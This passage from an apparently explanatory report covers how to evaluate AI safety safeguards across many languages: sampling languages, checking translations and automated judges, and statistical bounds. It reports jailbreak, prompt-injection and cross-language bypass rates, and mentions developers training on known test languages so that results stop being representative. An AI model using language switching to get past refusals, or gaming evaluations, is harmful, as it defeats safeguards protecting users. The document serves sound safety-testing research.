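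Linguists who need independent cases draw a probability sample, which to them means one with as few related languages as possible. In statistics the term is broader and covers any sample in which every item has a known chance of selection. Ploeger and colleagues point out that the linguists' kind of sample can't grow indefinitely. Once it has more languages than there are families, some must be related. Glottolog counts 429 families, including isolates, so a sample of unrelated languages can't be larger than that. The actual limit is lower because some families and isolates lack usable data.

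### Samples built for variety

When the aim is to find out whether anything unusual breaks a system, a few atypical languages are more useful than many typical ones. Rijkhoff and Bakker (1998), in *Language sampling*, distinguish random and probability samples from variety samples, which are designed to capture as much of the world's linguistic diversity as possible. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker (2021), in *Inclusive sampling and bias control in language typology*, explain that a probability sample shows how common each value of a linguistic feature is, while a variety sample is meant to include every value at least once.

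Linguists have several ways to draw a variety sample. The Diversity Value method, which Rijkhoff and Bakker helped to develop, scores each language family's diversity from the branches of its family tree and gives higher-scoring families more places in the sample. A family with many deep branches gets more places than one with the same number of languages that are all closely related. Miestamo, Bakker and Arppe compared this with the Genus-Macroarea method, which first divides languages into genera, groups of fairly close relatives such as the Germanic languages. It then gives each large region of the world places in proportion to its genealogical diversity.

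Both methods use ancestry as a stand-in for how languages work, but Ploeger and colleagues show that it is a rough one. They used Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical features in 2,467 languages and dialects. For 32% of these languages and dialects, the one with the most similar grammar belonged to a different family. Within most of the 25 largest families, two languages had the same values for fewer than 60% of features on average. A set with one language from each of ten families may therefore be less varied than it looks.

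Their alternative is to measure grammatical distance directly. They recode the features as 209 yes-or-no values, and for any two languages the distance then comes to

distance = √(209 × share of features on which the languages differ, among those recorded for both)

Using the share keeps a poorly documented language from looking close to the others just because few of its features are on record. An algorithm then picks a set of languages that are far apart. Linguists studying grammar avoid this approach because they would be choosing their evidence by the thing they want to measure, but that isn't a problem for someone measuring a model.

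Grammar may matter less to safeguards than the amount of safety data in a language, its script and its similarity to well-protected languages. Ploeger and colleagues' method also accepts other measures of distance between languages, so evaluators could use one that suits safeguards better once someone has shown which one does.

Languages have to be chosen as a set. Skow and colleagues looked for a few languages in which to train a model to forget something, so that the forgetting would spread to as many other languages as possible. The three languages that worked best individually did not reliably make the best group of three, presumably because the forgetting spread from them to some of the same languages. Similarly, the value of adding Portuguese to a test set depends on whether Spanish is already in it.

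Researchers in language technology often call their selection of languages diverse without checking that it is. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, found 110 papers that called their languages "typologically diverse", meaning varied in structure. The papers shared no definition of the term, and many didn't justify using it. Four did not name their languages. The others used a median of 11 languages, and one set consisted of only English, French and Spanish. The most common languages were English, German, Russian and Finnish, and no language from the Americas appeared in more than 10 papers.

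A set of languages dominated by one grammatical type can inflate a model's average score. The survey re-examined XTREME-R, a popular benchmark, and found that the model XLM-R averaged 77.3 on matching sentences across 41 languages, at least 28 of which build word forms mainly with suffixes. Averaging within each grammatical type first, and then across types, lowered the score to 64.9. Part of the drop comes from a single language with a score of 31.3, which then counted as much as all the suffixing languages together, so the lower figure is not simply the correct one. Any average over languages, including an average unsafe-response rate, can depend heavily on which languages are in the set.

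Adding languages does not always add much grammatical variety. In the papers surveyed, the range of grammatical features covered grew little beyond about 40 languages, because researchers tended to add languages that already had datasets, and these resembled the ones they had already included. MKQA, a question-answering dataset, has 25 languages, but 10 of them fall into four groups of closely related languages, one of which is Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

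### A plan for 120 languages

The following plan combines several of these methods, and all its numbers are illustrative. Suppose screening leaves 390 languages, each in its usual script, and the budget covers 120 of them.

The evaluators first choose 30 languages that they will definitely test, which statisticians call a certainty group. These are the languages people use most with the product, plus any that threat analysts have named. The evaluators then divide the other 360 into strata by language family and draw languages at random within each stratum, one in five for open testing and one in 20 for a secret reserve.

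| Stratum | Languages on the list | Open random draw | Secret reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic-Congo | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Indo-European | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Austronesian | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| Sino-Tibetan | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Afro-Asiatic | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Smaller families and isolates | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 360 | 72 | 18 |

Results from the certainty group support claims about its own 30 languages. With usage data, they can also support a claim about the average user, as long as those languages make up nearly all use. They cannot support claims about the other 360 languages, because the evaluators chose those 30 for being unusual.

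The evaluators can use the open draw to estimate what share of the 360 languages is weak. If 9 of the 72 languages drawn exceed the failure threshold, the estimate is 12.5%, or 45 languages, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. To estimate the share for the whole list, the evaluators add the certainty group's results without scaling them up. If one of the 30 languages in that group failed, the estimated total is 46 of 390, or 11.8%. Pooling the tests would give 10 of 102, or 9.8%, which is too low because the well-protected certainty group makes up 29% of the languages tested but only 8% of the list.

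Drawing within families guarantees that each stratum gets its share of the sample, which a single draw from all 360 languages might not do. It does not support a separate claim about each family, since four Afro-Asiatic languages, for example, are far too few. Evaluators who care more about small families and isolates could openly test 30 of those 60 languages instead of 12, if they had the money. Each tested language would then represent two languages instead of five, and the evaluators would have to weight the results accordingly.

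The reserve is there because developers learn which languages evaluators use. A company that knows the 72 can add safety data in those languages, and their results then no longer represent the rest. If the safeguard does much worse in the 18 secret languages than in the 72 open ones, targeted training is a likely reason. With only 18 languages, a small difference could easily be luck. The Frontier Model Forum recommends protected test sets and regular renewal because test items leak into training data, sometimes in translation. Once a developer has seen the reserve results and fixed the problems, the evaluators need to draw new reserve languages from the 270 that remain.

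Random selection only works if the evaluators keep to it. They should fix the list and the strata before drawing, and record how they drew. If they can't find a translator for a drawn language and swap in a neighbouring language that has translators, they are again choosing languages by how easy they are to test. It is better to leave the place empty and report how much the missing result could change the failure share. If 3 of 66 tested languages fail and another 6 were drawn but not tested, the failure share for all 72 is between 4.2%, if none of the 6 would have failed, and 12.5%, if all of them would have.

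The 120 tests cannot show that a determined attacker would find no weak language. That needs a separate search in which skilled testers test wherever they expect failures, including in languages just below the capability boundary. *Phenomenon-Based Language Sampling* (Miestamo, 2025) describes a similar approach in linguistics, where researchers studying a rare feature choose languages they already know to have it. Such a search is a good way to learn how a failure works and where it occurs, but its failure rate can't be used as an estimate for the whole list, because the testers went looking for failures.

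### Why a hand-picked set says nothing statistical about the rest

With a random draw, each of the 360 languages had the same chance of selection, so the tested languages differ from the untested ones only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. They can't do this for a hand-picked set, so a margin of error computed from one may cover the uncertainty about the test requests but not the uncertainty about the languages.

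Results from tested languages can overstate or understate how well safeguards work in untested ones. Benchmarks tend to cover languages that are easy to protect, so safeguards may well be weaker in the languages they leave out. Researchers who want to demonstrate a weakness pick languages where they expect one, so their results may make safeguards look weaker than they are elsewhere.

Hand-picking more languages does not fix this, as linguists found with the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a standard reference on grammar and sound features across the world's languages. *Sampling and genealogical coverage in WALS* compared the atlas's languages with those described well enough to be included. The core set of 200 languages had too many from Eurasia and too few from South America and New Guinea. The largest set, with 1,370 languages, had too many from North America and still too few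 South American and Papuan ones.

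## Making tests comparable from one language to another

Suppose testers send a model the same harmful requests in English and Telugu and get fewer harmful answers in Telugu. The safeguard may work better in Telugu, but it's also possible that the translator made the requests milder, the model misunderstood them, or the judge missed harmful answers in Telugu. Any of these errors can affect the results more than the real difference in how well the safeguard works in the two languages.

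Many of the examples below come from a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the partners translated more than 6,000 prompts, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, and had people check an automated judge's labels in each language.

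### Faulty translations

One English prompt in the exercise asked a model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay translation used *menyalin*, which means "copy", so the model received a milder request and was more likely to help. A judge given the Malay request will probably accept a helpful answer, which makes Malay look safer than it is, but a judge that compares the answer with the English original may count it as a failure, which makes Malay look less safe. Garbled translations mostly make a language look safer because they tend to produce useless answers. Requests left in English by mistake hide any difference between the languages.

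Translation errors are common. In a random sample of the Bengali and Malay items they were preparing for LinguaSafe, Ning and colleagues found that plain translation by a language model had error rates of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. Having a model assess and refine its translations before people revised them cut the rates to 12% and 3%. Not every error changes how harmful a request is, but 12% is still a lot when the gap between two languages may be only a few points. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports severe mistranslations in the human-translated MultiJail as well.

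The best check is for a native speaker to compare each translation with its original and judge whether the two mean the same thing and are equally harmful. Testers who can't read the language often use back-translation, in which a second translator turns the item back into English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) points out that the second translator adds errors, so a good translation can fail the check. A bad translation can also pass, because an idiom translated word for word may come back perfectly even if no native speaker would understand it.

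Another check is to compare two independent translations. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* kept only the items on which two translators roughly agreed, and this changed the unsafe-response rate by no more than 2.4 points in any language. That is mildly reassuring, though two translators can make the same mistake.

Software can also score every translation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) did this for 199 harmful prompts in five Indian languages, and native speakers reviewed a small sample. The average scores were nearly equal, from 0.858 to 0.881 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Al Sahili and colleagues warn that such scores are not calibrated across languages. They can help find the worst Tamil translations but can't show that the Tamil set is as good as the Hindi one.

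Al Sahili and colleagues used several of these checks when they translated seven English test sets into 11 languages. They found 274 items, or 1.2% of those audited, that were still in English despite passing every format check. They also had a language model label safety prompts as harmful or benign, one version at a time. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign in translation. Much of this difference may be noise, because the model's labels differed from the datasets' own on 11.3% of the English prompts. When given the original and translation side by side, the same model rated 99.6% of translations as faithful. The share of items damaged by translation could therefore be from under 1% to several percent, and only bilingual reviewers could narrow that range.

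Translation models sometimes refuse to translate harmful requests. If testers drop these requests without reporting it, the translated set may lose its most blatant ones. Al Sahili and colleagues initially had 978 failures, for various reasons, among the 6,820 translations in two of their seven sets. They retranslated the failed items from the English originals until four failures remained, and reported those four as missing.

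### Telling refusal from incomprehension

A model that doesn't understand a request rarely gives a useful harmful answer, so incomprehension nearly always makes a language look safer. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that would shift power, includes two extreme cases. Two models whose Swahili output was unusable had refusal rates of 86% and 48% in Swahili, compared with 8% and 18% in English. The researchers excluded both models from their main comparison. Adding back the models' results in the other languages did not change the main conclusions.

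*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) measures comprehension separately from safety. One of its six models, Aya 101, appeared 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension rate in Yoruba was 28%. The paper attributes the apparent safety gain to low comprehension, and gives the same explanation for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, which appeared 23 and 12 points safer.

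The remedy is to give incomprehension its own label, as Deng and colleagues did in 2023 with "invalid". *The Language Barrier* (2024) similarly measured how often models followed instructions separately from how often they gave harmful answers. Evaluators can then report a second rate next to the usual one:

unsafe rate among understood requests = unsafe answers ÷ (all answers − answers showing incomprehension)

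Excluding invalid answers raises Llama 2's rate from 1.3% to 2.2%, because so many of its Bengali answers were invalid. The usual rate, which includes them, describes what users get from the current model. The rate without them gives only a rough warning of what might happen once the model knows the language better, because the requests it understands now may be simpler than the rest.

Incomprehension can be hard to label. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* audited answers from small models in Igbo and Swahili. It classed 35.2% as garbled or barely fluent, 9.4% as misunderstandings, and 16.6% as too generic to act on. The generic answers are ambiguous because a model may be vague on purpose. Testers can compare them with the model's answers to harmless technical questions in the same language. If those are equally vague, the model probably lacks the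 ability to help.

Some answers show both refusal and incomprehension. In the joint exercise, a Telugu prompt asked whether a named pupil at a particular school was Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. One model garbled the pupil's and school's names, then refused on privacy grounds. Annotators also marked many Telugu answers as harmless because the answers were unrelated to the request. The partners added a "not applicable" label for unusual cases during the exercise and recommend more labels for future exercises.

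A model can also understand a harmful request in another language but give a less useful answer than it would in English. Al Sahili and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-8B with long role-play prompts designed to get past safeguards. When the model did not refuse, its answers averaged 73 out of 100 for harmfulness in English and 51 in other languages. Part of the gap may come from the researchers' limit of 768 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per answer. Many other languages need more tokens than English to convey the same content, so the limit cut off more answers in those languages.

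### Checking the judge in each language

The Japanese partners compared the automated judge's labels with human ones on 400 answers from each model:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Unacceptable answers the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers the judge wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |

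Japanese looked about twice as safe under the judge's labels as under the human labels for one model, and nearly three times as safe for the other. Across the exercise, the most common reason for disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway, which the judge often accepted. The judge also made the opposite error, flagging some Kiswahili answers that people considered acceptable.

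Evaluators who know a judge's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the earlier formula for the measured rate:

true rate ≈ (measured rate − share of safe answers wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of harmful answers caught − share of safe answers wrongly flagged)

The judge's error rates have to be measured in the language being tested. Suppose the judge catches 90% of unacceptable answers in English and wrongly flags none. Using those figures to correct the first model's rate of unacceptable answers in Japanese would raise it from 10.3% to only 11.4%, but people found 20.3%. Error rates also differ between models, so pooling them can mislead. In Japanese, the judge caught 51% of the first model's unacceptable answers but only 37% of the second's.

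A validation sample has to include answers the judge accepted, because checking only the flagged ones cannot reveal the harmful answers it missed. It also has to be large enough to estimate precisely what share of harmful answers the judge catches. If 5% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten harmful ones, which is too few. The human annotators should not see the judge's labels. In the joint exercise they could see them, which may have pulled their own labels towards the judge's and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

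Some researchers translate answers into English before judging them. Deng and colleagues did this, arguing that safety evaluation doesn't need high-quality translation. That is plausible for blatant harm, but some failures depend on a single detail. When the Canadian partners asked for secret defence information in Farsi, the models refused to disclose any, but one answer recommended sharing such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, and the judge accepted that answer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study in 28 languages in which model judges struggled with harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions. Mustafa and Wu add that multilingual safety tools often inherit the skews of the datasets behind them.

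Human judges vary too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and one person sometimes changed a label on a second reading. Over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, but the rest may have come from annotators applying different standards. Shared examples of borderline answers and a second annotator for each language would reduce this inconsistency.

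### Translated, adapted and native requests

LinguaSafe has 45,000 items in 12 languages. Some are translated from English, some are translated and adapted to the local culture, and some are native-language material from forums, social media and other online sources.

Translated requests test whether protection against a known harm carries over to another language. They can miss local harms, and an accurate translation may not be harmful everywhere. One Cantonese prompt in the joint exercise concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the reviewer applied Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired. An adapted version could use a poem still under copyright. Native requests can reveal failures involving local slurs, laws or informal speech that nobody would think to write in English. LinguaSafe's native items probably lack harms that automated filters don't recognize,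 because Ning and colleagues used such filters to select harmful material.

Comparing languages directly requires matched items, which are requests with the same meaning and severity in each language. Otherwise, a higher unsafe-response rate in Hungarian than in Thai may only mean that the Hungarian requests were harder to refuse. With matched items, testers can count the requests that draw an unsafe response in one language but not the other. The Korean partners found 98 attacks that succeeded only in Korean and 29 that succeeded only in English. If the two languages did not really differ, these counts should be about equal, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

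Adapted items can be matched across languages if reviewers confirm that the changes kept their severity the same. Native items usually can't be matched, so evaluators should report them separately and use them to find failures rather than to rank languages.

### Results of the Singapore-led exercise

The partners tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) but did not say which results belonged to which model. The full set had 251 prompts on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. On average, people rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10–15% of those in English. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest overall. English did worse than some other languages on privacy, trailing the best by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

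| Language | Safety results | Judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Prompt injections succeeded 63.7% and 33% of the time for the two models, against 26.3% and 23% in English | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Inconsistent, with many irrelevant answers | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Weaker than English for both models | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 21 of 496 cases were acceptable in English but not in Farsi | 8.9% |
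| French | About 1% from English on average, but 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injection | 8.3% |
| Korean | More vulnerable than English to prompt injection | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili | The two models differed by up to 31 points in a category | 5% or less |
| Malay | Generally weaker than English | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | No significant difference from English | 5% or less |

A prompt injection is text meant to make a model ignore its earlier instructions. The Cantonese and Farsi tests used a subset of the prompts that left out prompt injections, which were the hardest, so their results are not comparable with the Japanese or Korean ones.

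The 8.3% disagreement in the table seems to reflect mostly disputes about whether an answer was a refusal, which matter less for safety. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 97% of the time, but on two of the datasets they disagreed on whether it was a refusal in 8% of cases. Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative because they used a single run per language and few annotators.

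### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The October 2026 paper looks only at requests that a model handled safely in English:

bypass rate = requests handled safely in English but unsafely in translation ÷ requests handled safely in English

Mean bypass rates, the share of requests answered safely in English that got unsafe answers in another language, ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. These rates don't measure the difference in safety between English and the other languages. For example, a model might give unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and to 20 of the same requests in Igbo, with only 4 in common. Of the 80 requests it answered safely in English, 16 got unsafe answers in Igbo, so the bypass rate is 20% even though the model is equally unsafe in both languages. The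 bypass rate estimates how often an attacker would succeed by trying another language after a refusal. Showing that a language has weaker protection also requires counting the requests that became safer in translation.

The bypasses were concentrated in some language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. However, the ranking of these families is confounded with degenerate translations (broken output from the translation system), so it may partly reflect where translation fails. The models also differed in which families they were weakest in, and those differences remained under every control Migone applied, so bad translations alone are less likely to explain them.

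Migone also calculated the bypass rates with three conditioning schemes, different ways of taking the English results into account. All three estimate the same quantity from the same answers, yet nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scheme. Such rankings can be fragile partly because a model with weak English safeguards has already failed the hardest requests in English, so its bypass rate covers an easier set of requests. The study is evidence that English results don't carry over reliably to other languages, but it is a poor basis for choosing between the ten models.

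The research comes from Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In November 2025, Welo Data announced a study with the same numbers of models and languages (Welo Data, 2025), and the company's *Global Security Blind Spots* has the same main title as the paper. If the paper uses the same data, its models are at least a year old. The announcement gives a total of 210,000 model-prompt pairs, or about 266 per model in each language.

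### Languages without a qualified reviewer

For many languages, testers will not find anyone qualified to check the translations and label the answers. A reviewer has to read both languages well and know enough about local law and usage to recognize harm. Without one, testers can leave the language out of the coverage claim, or keep it and widen the stated uncertainty.

Leaving a language out is simpler, but evaluators should do so before drawing a random sample and list the languages they removed. If a reviewer drops out after the draw, their language stays in the sample as a missing result, like any other drawn language that nobody could test.

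Widening the uncertainty requires a plausible range for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge flags 2% of answers in an unreviewed language and wrongly flags none. If it caught between 40% and 90% of harmful answers in the reviewed languages, the true rate of harmful answers could be from 2.2% to 5%. With a failure threshold of 3%, the result is inconclusive. Even this range may be too narrow, because languages without reviewers also tend to have little data, and the judge may do worse in them. If it caught only 20% of harmful answers there, the true rate would be 10%.

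No similar formula covers mistranslation or incomprehension, so it is usually better to leave out a language in which nobody has checked for either. Al Sahili and colleagues plan to report the number of completed human reviews for each language and not to count a missing review as a success. This also helps anyone who later audits the part of the test set in a single language.

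## Calculating what a sample of languages supports

Once the tests are valid, the evaluator has to work out what the results show about requests and languages outside the sample. The simplest case is a test in which every answer was safe.

### When no answer was harmful

Suppose a system's true unsafe-response rate is p, and an evaluator sends it n independent requests. All n answers will be safe with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, that would take a lot of luck, so the evaluator can rule out any p for which the probability is below 5%. The highest rate still in play satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

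95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n unless the test is very small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the exact formula has the advantage of working at any confidence level. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Answers, all of them safe | 95% upper bound on the unsafe-response rate |
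|---|---|
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to eight published test suites. AdvBench has 520 requests and the largest suite has 2,100, so even a system that passes every request in one of these suites could have a failure rate of 0.14% or more. A model that fails on one request in 1,000 would get through 520 requests without a failure 59% of the time. Comparing two systems takes more data than putting an upper limit on one system's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 requests for each system.

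The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound over many repeated tests. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that it is not the probability that this particular system's rate is below the bound. The formula assumes the evaluator fixed n in advance. An evaluator who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a sequential method, which accounts for the repeated looks. In 2026 the AI Security Institute released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

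*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* tested Llama 3.1-8B on 75 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, in English and in machine translation. The 75 exclude 25 copyright requests from the original sample, which turned out to measure whether the model could reproduce song lyrics in each language. None of the 75 English answers was unsafe, but the bound still allows a true rate of up to 3.9%. In the other five languages, 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe: 7 in Hindi, 8 in Swahili, 8 in Bengali, 7 in Yoruba and 5 in Tagalog.

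If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in that direction would arise by chance about 13 times in 10,000, according to the paper's significance test. That test wrongly treats all 450 answers as independent.

### Why 375 answers are not 375 observations

The same software translated all 75 Yoruba requests, the same model answered them with the same grasp of Yoruba, and the same judge labelled the answers. If the software translates Yoruba badly, it affects all 75 results. We would therefore learn less about other languages from a 76th Yoruba request than from a first request in Hausa.

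Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which Leslie Kish published in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective number of observations. Suppose the groups are the five languages, with m = 75 and ρ = 0.05. The design effect is 4.7, so the 375 answers give about as much information as 80 independent ones. The margin of error on the 9.3% estimate grows from about 3 percentage points to more than 6.

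Adding requests in the same five languages would hardly help. However large m gets, the effective number can't exceed the number of languages divided by ρ, so only adding languages can raise that limit. Here the limit is 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100, and the first 75 requests per language already bring the effective number to 80.

The 0.05 is an assumption, and there is no sign of a correlation that high in the test results. The counts of 7, 8, 8, 7 and 5 vary less than chance alone would usually make them. But this is little reassurance, because five languages are far too few to estimate ρ and these five were not drawn at random. Studies in other settings have measured much larger correlations. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered 120 prompts five times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ*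 (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, questions built from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9. With groups of around 45 questions, the design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions.

Reusing the same requests in every language creates a second dependence. A request that is easy to refuse in Hindi is probably easy to refuse in Tagalog as well. When every request appears in every language, the two effects roughly add:

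design effect ≈ 1 + (requests per language − 1) × ρ for languages + (languages − 1) × ρ for requests

The 2023 results for GPT-4 suggested a correlation of a little under 0.2 between languages on the same request. With correlations of 0.2 for requests and 0.05 for languages, the illustration gives 1 + 3.7 + 0.8 = 5.5, so the 375 answers are worth about 375 / 5.5 = 68 independent ones.

Reusing the same requests is an advantage, though, when comparing one language with another. *Who Gets Named* explains that when models answer the same prompts, the shared prompts cancel out of the comparison, so widening the margin of error would be a correction in the wrong direction. A similar calculation works for the Llama test. Suppose English were no safer than the other five languages on any request. If a request failed in exactly one of its six versions, there is a 5/6 chance that it failed in a language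 other than English. The chance that none of 35 such requests failed in English is (5/6)^35, or about 0.17%, and it is lower if some requests failed in several languages. The test therefore strongly supports the finding that English did better than these five languages on these 75 requests.

English being the safest of the six languages does not establish that it is safer than languages in general, because a language picked at random would also be the safest of six one time in six.

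Asking the same question repeatedly adds even less. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single answer disagreed with the majority for about 7.5% of prompts. Three answers per prompt reduced this to 5%. Repeats help show whether a particular request gets through, but an evaluator who counts them as new requests overstates the sample size.

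Kaur found this ambiguity in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gives four failures among 328 prompts, with five sampled responses for each prompt. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters too, but calculating it would require knowing how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

The effective number of observations is useful for judging the precision of an average, but Kaur warns against putting it into the zero-failure formula because that formula needs a whole number of independent trials. Evaluators should report the exact bound for the actual count next to one from a model that includes the correlation, such as the beta distribution used earlier for any-language failure rates. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) adds that the correction depends on which quantity is being estimated. In its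 collection of 946 documents, grouping cut the effective sample by a factor of 3.1 for a cutoff at the 80% level but only 1.6 at the 95% level. A correction calculated for the average unsafe-response rate may therefore be wrong for the share of languages above a threshold.

### How many languages and how many requests

A claim about most languages on a list involves two samples, one of languages and one of requests within each language. The following example shows how much testing is needed to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of languages have an unsafe-response rate above 1%.

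A language is weak here if its failure rate is above 1%. With 299 requests, a weak language produces no failures at most 0.99^299 = 4.95% of the time, so the test detects it at least 95.05% of the time. If 1% of all languages were weak, a randomly drawn language would be weak and detected with probability at least 0.01 × 0.9505, or about 0.0095. The chance that L randomly drawn languages all produce no failures is then at most (1 − 0.0095)^L, which drops below 5% at L = 314. The evaluator therefore needs 314 × 299 = 93,886 judged answers, all of them safe.

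Vets solve the same problem when they look for disease in herds. *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae* describes a survey of Swedish sheep designed to have 95% confidence of detecting infection if 1% of herds were infected. Given a 95% chance of identifying each infected herd tested, the survey needed 315 herds, one more than the calculation above, probably because of rounding. The organizers drew 474 in case many farmers did not respond. Drawing extra languages is also sensible when testing depends on finding translators.

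The evaluator could send fewer than 299 requests per language, because the 95% confidence applies to the whole test. With 100 requests each, the evaluator would miss a weak language more often but could make up for it by drawing 472 languages. That takes 47,200 answers, about half as many as before. But each language needs a translator and a reviewer, so adding 158 languages may well cost more than the 46,686 answers saved.

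Accounting for the finite length of a list reduces the required sample only slightly if the list is long. If 1% of a list of 7,000 languages are weak, 70 are weak, and each draw that isn't one of them slightly raises the chance that the next one is. This reduces the requirement from 314 languages to about 308. *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan*, which covers animal diseases in India, uses formulas that make this correction for both villages and animals.

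The correction makes a larger difference on a short list. The illustrative plan in an earlier section drew 72 languages from 360. If all 72 passed, and the tests would have exposed any weak language among them, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 13 of the 360 were weak, or 3.6%. Without the correction, the bound would be 4.1%. This calculation treats the draw as a simple random one and ignores the division into families. If 9 of the 72 failed, as in that plan, the share of weak languages would probably be between about 7% and 22%, or 24 to 80 of the 360.

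The figure of 94,000 answers rests on several assumptions, and most of them are generous:

- The evaluator draws the languages at random from the list and completes every test.
- The 299 requests in each language are independent draws from all the harmful requests that the claim covers. Variations on 30 templates don't qualify.
- Each language gets its own draw of requests. If the same 299 go to all 314 languages and happen to miss the kind of request that fails, they miss it everywhere.
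- The judge recognizes every harmful answer. In the Singapore-led exercise, the judge caught only 51% of one model's unacceptable answers in Japanese. With a judge like that in every language, the evaluator would need 586 requests per language and about 184,000 answers in all.
- The translations are faithful and the model understands them.
- The system stays the same throughout, including its filters.

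Requiring no failures would also reject good systems. Suppose a system gives harmful answers at a rate of 0.1% in every language, a tenth of the limit. It has no weak languages, but it would be expected to give about 94 harmful answers in this test, with at least one in about a quarter of the languages. A practical plan therefore has to allow some failures and use a statistical model to distinguish weak languages from those where failures happened by chance.

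### Sharing information between languages

With 20 requests in each of 100 languages, an evaluator could estimate each language's rate separately, but a clean result in 20 requests only bounds that rate at 14%. Pooling all 2,000 answers gives a precise average but hides differences between languages. A hierarchical model is a compromise that estimates the average, the spread between languages and each language's own rate at the same time. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

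One common version predicts the log-odds of a harmful answer, which are the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

log-odds for a request in a language = overall level + effect of the language + effect of the request

The model treats the language effects and the request effects as draws from two separate bell curves, and estimates the width of each from the data. This accounts for both kinds of dependence in the Llama test.

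The beta distribution makes the pooling easier to see. If the rates in different languages follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then

estimated rate in a language = (a + harmful answers) ÷ (a + b + all answers)

If a = 2.5 and b = 47.5, the average rate is 5%. A language with no failures in 20 requests gets an estimate of 3.6%, because 20 requests are not enough to show that it differs much from the rest. With no failures in 300 requests, the estimate falls to 0.7%. A language with 4 failures in 20 requests has an observed rate of 20% but an estimate of 9.3%.

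That last adjustment reduces the average error over all languages, but it can hide a real weakness in one language. For safety testing, the upper end of each language's range matters more than the estimate. A language with 4 failures in 20 needs more testing, regardless of its adjusted estimate.

Government bodies on both sides of the Atlantic have recommended such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and free software from the UK AI Security Institute, designed for expensive tests that may provide fewer than 20 results per evaluation, where the usual methods are unreliable. The framework is Bayesian, so the evaluator states a range of values considered plausible before the test, called a prior, and the software updates it with the results. The software then gives a range of probable rates, which helps when a result falls close to a limit. Luettgau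 and colleagues point out that few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% dangerous.

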